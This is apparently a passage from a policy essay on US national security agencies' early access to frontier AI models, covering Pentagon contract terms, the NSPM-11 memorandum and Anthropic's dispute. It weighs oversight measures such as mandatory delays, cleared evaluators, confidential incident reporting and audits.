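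OpenAI has published some of the terms of its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This clause may forbid very little, because the department's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each shot. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they are later loosened. But the published text gives a date for the directive only in its passage on testing, not in the one on human control.

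The cloud arrangement is probably the stronger limit, since a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a data centre. But the model can still help officers choose targets, and Michael said that Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT.

In March OpenAI added a promise that the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use its models for domestic surveillance. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card". An agency that collected Americans' messages while looking for messages from foreigners could say it hadn't intended to.

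### What NSPM-11 tells agencies to demand

Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, turned the Pentagon's position in this dispute into policy for all national security agencies. Section 2(c) requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that without the government's knowledge and approval, no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on.

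The rule covers what a company can do, even if the company never does it, so it would be hard to reconcile with a developer's right to cut off service after a breach. OpenAI's filters could also be a problem, because the company controls them and they can block requests. The section's grammar leaves some doubt about whether approval can excuse blocking or only changes to the system. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the rule as forbidding companies to disable, degrade or modify a system "without prior approval". On that reading, approval can excuse blocking too, and an agency could accept the filters when it signs the contract.

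Part of this rule has a sound safety reason. Troops could die if a supplier switched off a system during an operation, and an agency's tests are of little use if the supplier can later change the model without telling anyone. But the rule could also delay an urgent correction while officials consider whether to approve it.

Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the policy. One refusal during negotiations would not obviously count as a pattern. An agency head can legally keep a model the agency needs by granting an exception of up to a year for purposes such as testing or urgent operations, but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

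The Council on Foreign Relations describes the memorandum as a way for the government to gain leverage over companies whose best models it can't build itself. Agencies offer contracts and help with security, and they can end a contract if the company keeps a "kill switch".

### When one company's refusal delays use

A buyer that ignores price can still change supplier. Suppose the best model is $L$ months ahead of the best one whose maker accepts the buyer's terms, and that approving and installing the other supplier's product takes $S$ months. If the buyer starts preparing at once, and can install later models from that supplier without further delay, the refusal holds it up by

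$$D = \max(L, S)$$

If a developer is three months ahead of its rivals and the buyer needs seven months to switch suppliers, the developer's refusal delays the buyer by seven months. If the buyer can switch in one month because it has already approved several suppliers, the delay is three months. If it can switch in one month and a rival's model is already just as good, the delay is one month. A refusal can delay the buyer indefinitely only if every other company with a good enough model also refuses.

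Unlimited money makes a refusal less effective, because the buyer can pay to keep several suppliers ready at once. NSPM-11 tells agencies to quickly bring in models from multiple companies and to adapt open-source models, whose makers can't withdraw copies an agency has already downloaded.

Anthropic's refusal seems to have caused little delay. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, had accepted "any lawful use" on classified networks, according to a Guardian report relayed by NCT. The full switch took about seven months, but the Pentagon could keep using Claude in the meantime, and Central Command reportedly used it in the Iran war after the ban. Michael said that Maven's users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had a strong incentive to say so, and no public test compares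 the three models on military work.

A clearly better model gives its developer more bargaining power. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April, weeks after the Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk. Officials were still discussing joint work on Mythos with Anthropic when Judge Lin ruled. This advantage can be short-lived. About seven weeks after Anthropic disclosed Mythos, OpenAI was showing the government GPT-5.6, whose hacking abilities also worried officials.

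Refusing can also cost a company much more than the contract it gives up. Anthropic told the appeals court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), whereas its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If other companies agree, joint refusal becomes less likely.

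### Whether a company should set the limits

Critics of Anthropic argue that elected leaders and their officials should decide how to use the military, within the law. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court.

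Requiring a developer's permission for exceptions could also be impractical. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. During a missile attack, nobody would have time for that call. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its two usage limits. But Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, also objects to companies making decisions in war that are the duty of states.

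Anthropic defends its proposed limits on the grounds that it knows how its models fail. Amodei wrote that the limits came from this knowledge, not from a judgment about how the military runs its operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

This defence is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Whether Claude can attack targets reliably without a person is a technical question, and the developer may have evidence that the buyer lacks. Tests could show when the limit was no longer necessary. An AI company has no special expertise in how far a government may watch its own citizens, which is a political question, but it can still refuse to sell a tool for that purpose, as other companies can.

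A company can also easily remove limits that depend on its own principles, and a change in its managers or finances may lead it to do so. OpenAI banned military use of its models until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025.

### Failures the developer can't see

A developer that wanted only to learn from failures would still need the agency's help. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude or alter the model once it is in use. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model themselves, and Anthropic only answers their questions and comments. The company said it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance, which could mean that the model works well or that customers don't report its mistakes.

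When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he didn't know. He must therefore have based his separate statement that a human, not Claude, made the final decision either on what others told him or on his understanding of how the system worked.

OpenAI may be in a better position, because its engineers work with the users and its filters process their requests. But an engineer who sees a failure on a secret network can't describe it to a colleague who lacks clearance, even if that colleague knows how to fix it.

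Corrections can also fail to reach the military. A deployed copy of Claude never changes, so to correct a fault Anthropic has to replace it with a newly trained model, which the Pentagon has to test and approve. If public users discover a serious fault and Anthropic corrects it within a week, the old model can keep making the same mistake on a classified network until officials install the new one.

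## Measures that would give time back

A fault in a model can stay uncorrected because nobody noticed it, because those who noticed kept quiet, or because everyone started relying on the model before anyone could fix it. A delay helps with the last problem. The other measures in this section make it more likely that someone finds and reports faults in the time available.

### A delay that binds every user

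*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a US law that would include a waiting period during which nobody could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The aim is to stop AI from speeding up its own development so much that people can no longer control it.

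This wait would not stop an intelligence agency from using the model, because it restricts only AI research. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) also describes the proposed law as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, so an agency that trained its own model would probably be exempt. The proposal would lengthen the time between model generations, but not the time between an agency's first use of a model and everyone else's.

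A wait that also bound agencies could work like this:

1. An outside evaluator measures the new model against a threshold set in advance.
2. If the model exceeds it, the developer's staff, agencies and selected partners may test the model but may not use it for their own work.
3. Testers report serious faults to the developer, which corrects them or warns future users.
4. When the period ends, everyone may start using the model, unless the evaluator extends the wait.
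5. In an emergency, an official outside the agency can grant a written exception with an end date.

The benefit of a mandatory wait depends on why the agency is ahead. Selected users had Mythos 63 days before the public got a similar model. A 90-day wait for everyone would have removed that lead, and a 60-day wait would have cut it to three days. A lead that comes from price is harder to remove. In the grid-puzzle example, a buyer that ignored price was about 14 months ahead. A 90-day wait would cut this to about 11 months if prices kept falling during it. It would change nothing if even the agency had to wait a year for the price to drop, because the 90 days would already be over.

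Waiting sets developers back against their competitors. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" when US rivals are only months apart. Anthropic has also adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors. Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, calculates that six generations of models would give only 84 extra days at that rate. Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would give 360 to 540. Parekh reports that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, opposed Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September.

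A developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, each below the threshold. Checking compliance would also require records of who used a model and for what. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that would give the federal government such information about companies' AI research. An agency would have to keep similar records and let someone with a security clearance read them.

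Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If agencies receive those models during the pause, they get further ahead. The terms on which agencies could use the models are not public. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not released its framework for reviewing new models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had asked the White House to publish the framework, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

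### Evaluators with security clearances

Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with almost the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to allow this. One evaluator, the non-profit METR, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Evaluators can therefore see a great deal that they can't make public. If they work only at the developer, they also can't see what its model does on a secret network.

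An agency would need its own evaluators, hired by an outside body. Each month they could check the model's answers in a random sample of finished tasks against the original evidence. They would describe any faults to the developer's security-cleared engineers, send a full report to the congressional intelligence committees and publish a short unclassified summary.

If a model fails once in 1,000 tasks, checking 3,000 random tasks gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. At two hours a task, this would take three or four people a year of work, which is cheap compared with a $200 million contract. If the model fails only once in 10,000 tasks, the same work has a 26% chance of finding a failure. The evaluators should therefore also test cases where they expect failures, such as buildings whose use has changed since the last intelligence report.

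Agencies will object that every additional person with access could leak. Clearing new evaluators can also take months, and a short head start may be over by then. An agency could also revoke the clearance of an evaluator who finds embarrassing faults, so someone outside the agency should have to approve any revocation.

### Confidential incident reports

Aviation has a system for sharing failures that people would rather hide. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

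In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The system works in these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report.
2. NASA's analysts read it, call the person if they need details, and then remove everything that could identify them.
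3. They warn the FAA or the industry about urgent hazards.
4. They add anonymous reports to a public database.

Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Nobody can say how many crashes the reporting system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same period. But two million reports are good evidence that people will admit mistakes to an organization they trust.

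For AI, agencies could report faults to an office whose staff have security clearances but neither use the models for operations nor punish anyone, which rules out the NSA. The office would compare reports from different agencies, tell the developer about faults and publish a summary within, say, 30 days. After a strike like the one on Minab, it could explain that a target database had missed a building's change of use and advise users to check old records against recent images, without having to name the country.

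In the earlier example with a 24-month head start, a summary within a month of the first serious failure would give companies 20 months to act on it. An explanation that took as long as Patriot's would come too late.

The scheme would miss failures that nobody notices. A pilot usually knows when the aircraft has flown too low, but an analyst may never learn that a model wrongly dismissed a message. Agencies may also fear that summaries will help an enemy, but the White House has already taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes in his essay. If officials can find wording that is safe to send to a rival government, they can probably do the same for American companies.

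The US Navy shows that a secret programme can be strict about safety without telling the public much. One organisation, Naval Reactors, is responsible for how the Navy's reactors are designed and run and how their crews are trained. Its director serves for eight years and doesn't answer to the captains who want their ships at sea. The Navy counts more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. That record is very good, although it is too short to rule out a true accident rate as high as about one in 2,300 reactor-years. AI would be harder to oversee in this way, because the Navy keeps the same reactor designs for decades, while an agency may change its AI model several times a year.

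### Trials before wide use

A rule could require an agency in a hurry to start with minor work, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to do anyway. At first, staff would do the same tasks as the model and ignore its answers until they compared the results. A small team would then use the answers but check each one. Other teams would get the model only if its error rate stayed below a limit chosen before the trial.

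An agency that runs 550 tasks a day could test a model on 3,000 tasks in less than six days. If the model never failed, the agency could be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 would take 55 days. Only the shorter trial fits within the Pentagon's target of giving staff new models within 30 days of release, so officials who care about that target have a reason to oppose the longer one. Trials also take staff time, since people have to do the same work as the model.

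The agency could undermine the trial by testing easy cases or by letting it continue until everyone depended on the system. It could also waive the trial, so every waiver should stay with the model's records, as waivers did for Apollo's computers. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress proposes that Congress add safeguards to the next defence bill, which could make such a rule binding.

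### Outside audits under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the Trump administration uses for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. They include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to set standards for their controls in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so some auditors may start before they have an agreed standard to apply.

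An auditor could help with failures at an agency by tracing one complaint through the developer's records, which should show when it arrived, who investigated it and when a corrected model went back to the agency. The auditor can't discover complaints the agency never sent, and may need a clearance to read those it did send.

The companies pay for the audits and can choose auditors who are unlikely to cause trouble. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the deal as "police yourselves". Two weeks before the signing, more than a dozen groups asked Senate leaders for independent, mandatory audits in a letter published by ARI (2026). The groups also asked for evaluations before companies use new models internally, which would cover the head start developers get from using their own models before release.

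### What the bills in Congress would cover

Three major proposals from members of Congress could turn voluntary steps into law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None had become law by 4 December.

Each bill's definitions determine whether its rules would cover a model that only a national security agency uses.

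| Proposal | Main approach | When it could cover an agency-only model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | If the duties begin before a model's public release |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | If supplying one agency counts as "release" |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | If evaluators may examine every model a company trains |

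An exemption for national security systems could cancel any of these answers, so it makes sense to check for one first. The definition of "developer" matters too. New York's, for example, leaves out agencies that train their own models. Even a law that covers the model may not limit how the agency uses it. The agency could take a model that a regulator had thoroughly tested and approved, and still use it with outdated target data.

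Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again in the next one. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that it would then have to survive a presidential veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as a chance to pass lighter rules.

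### Would delay help rivals?

The strongest argument against a binding delay is that China might not wait. Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to Parekh. If every new model set the United States back a full 90 days, the lead would be gone after two to four models. A military that followed the rule could then face an enemy with better AI.

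Amodei's version would hold a company back less than that, because the company could still sell the new model and continue its research with older ones. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's other replies, which are that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as tighter limits on chip exports, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Both replies depend on the size of the lead, which is hard to measure and could shrink.

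Time spent on security can also protect the lead. If China stole a model, it would catch up without training one. Anthropic says it delayed its next model partly to protect the model's weights. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

A military gains little by using a system early if it then has to restrict the system, as happened with Patriot's automatic mode. This is a good reason to test weapons before using them, though it won't persuade a commander who is losing a battle and has no better weapon.

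The objection is much weaker against incident reports and audits, since an agency can use a model while both are under way. The objection is most convincing when a rival already has an equivalent model and the agency needs its own for an urgent task. A delay should allow exceptions for such cases, but officials shouldn't be able to use them to get a model for routine work.

### The case for early defensive use

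An agency's early access can make the public safer. If attackers will soon have models that find weaknesses in software, defenders need to find and fix those weaknesses first. Mythos found flaws in classified US systems within hours, and Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding its 18,000 issues, according to Parekh. Making defenders wait 90 days could leave such flaws open that much longer.

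This benefits the public only if the agency shares what it finds. Suppose attackers get an equally capable model 63 days after the NSA does, and software makers and their customers need 30 days to fix a flaw. If the NSA reports the flaw on day 14, the fix is in place on day 44. If it keeps the flaw secret until day 40 to use in its own hacking, the fix is in place on day 70, a week after attackers get the model.

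The government has a channel for sharing such flaws. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that President Trump's June order on AI told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and ways to fix them. But CISA still had no access to Mythos two weeks after Anthropic disclosed it. A useful measure of whether early access is protecting the public would be the share of discovered flaws that the agency reported to software makers and how quickly it reported them.

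A binding delay could exempt an agency's searches for flaws in its own systems and in widely used software, if the agency reports any flaw it finds within a fixed number of days. Breaking into a foreign network would not be exempt, even if the agency called it defence.

### Choosing a measure

1. Find out why the agency is ahead. A delay for everyone can remove a lead that comes from early access, but it will do little about a long lead that comes from money.
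2. Ask whether staff would notice a failure. If not, start with a trial and cleared evaluators, because there may be nothing for an incident system to collect.
3. If staff notice failures but keep quiet, set up confidential reporting and protect the people who use it.
4. Compare the time a measure needs with the length of the head start. If the agency is only nine weeks ahead, use evaluators who already have clearances.
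5. Work out what waiting would cost, including attacks that early use could prevent. Exempt defensive work only if the agency shares the flaws it finds.
6. Check who can make the measure binding. An agency head can order a trial today, a developer can ask for incident notices in its next contract, and an evaluator the agency can't dismiss probably requires a law.
7. Before the agency starts, write down which results would stop it from expanding its use of the model, and who may overrule them.
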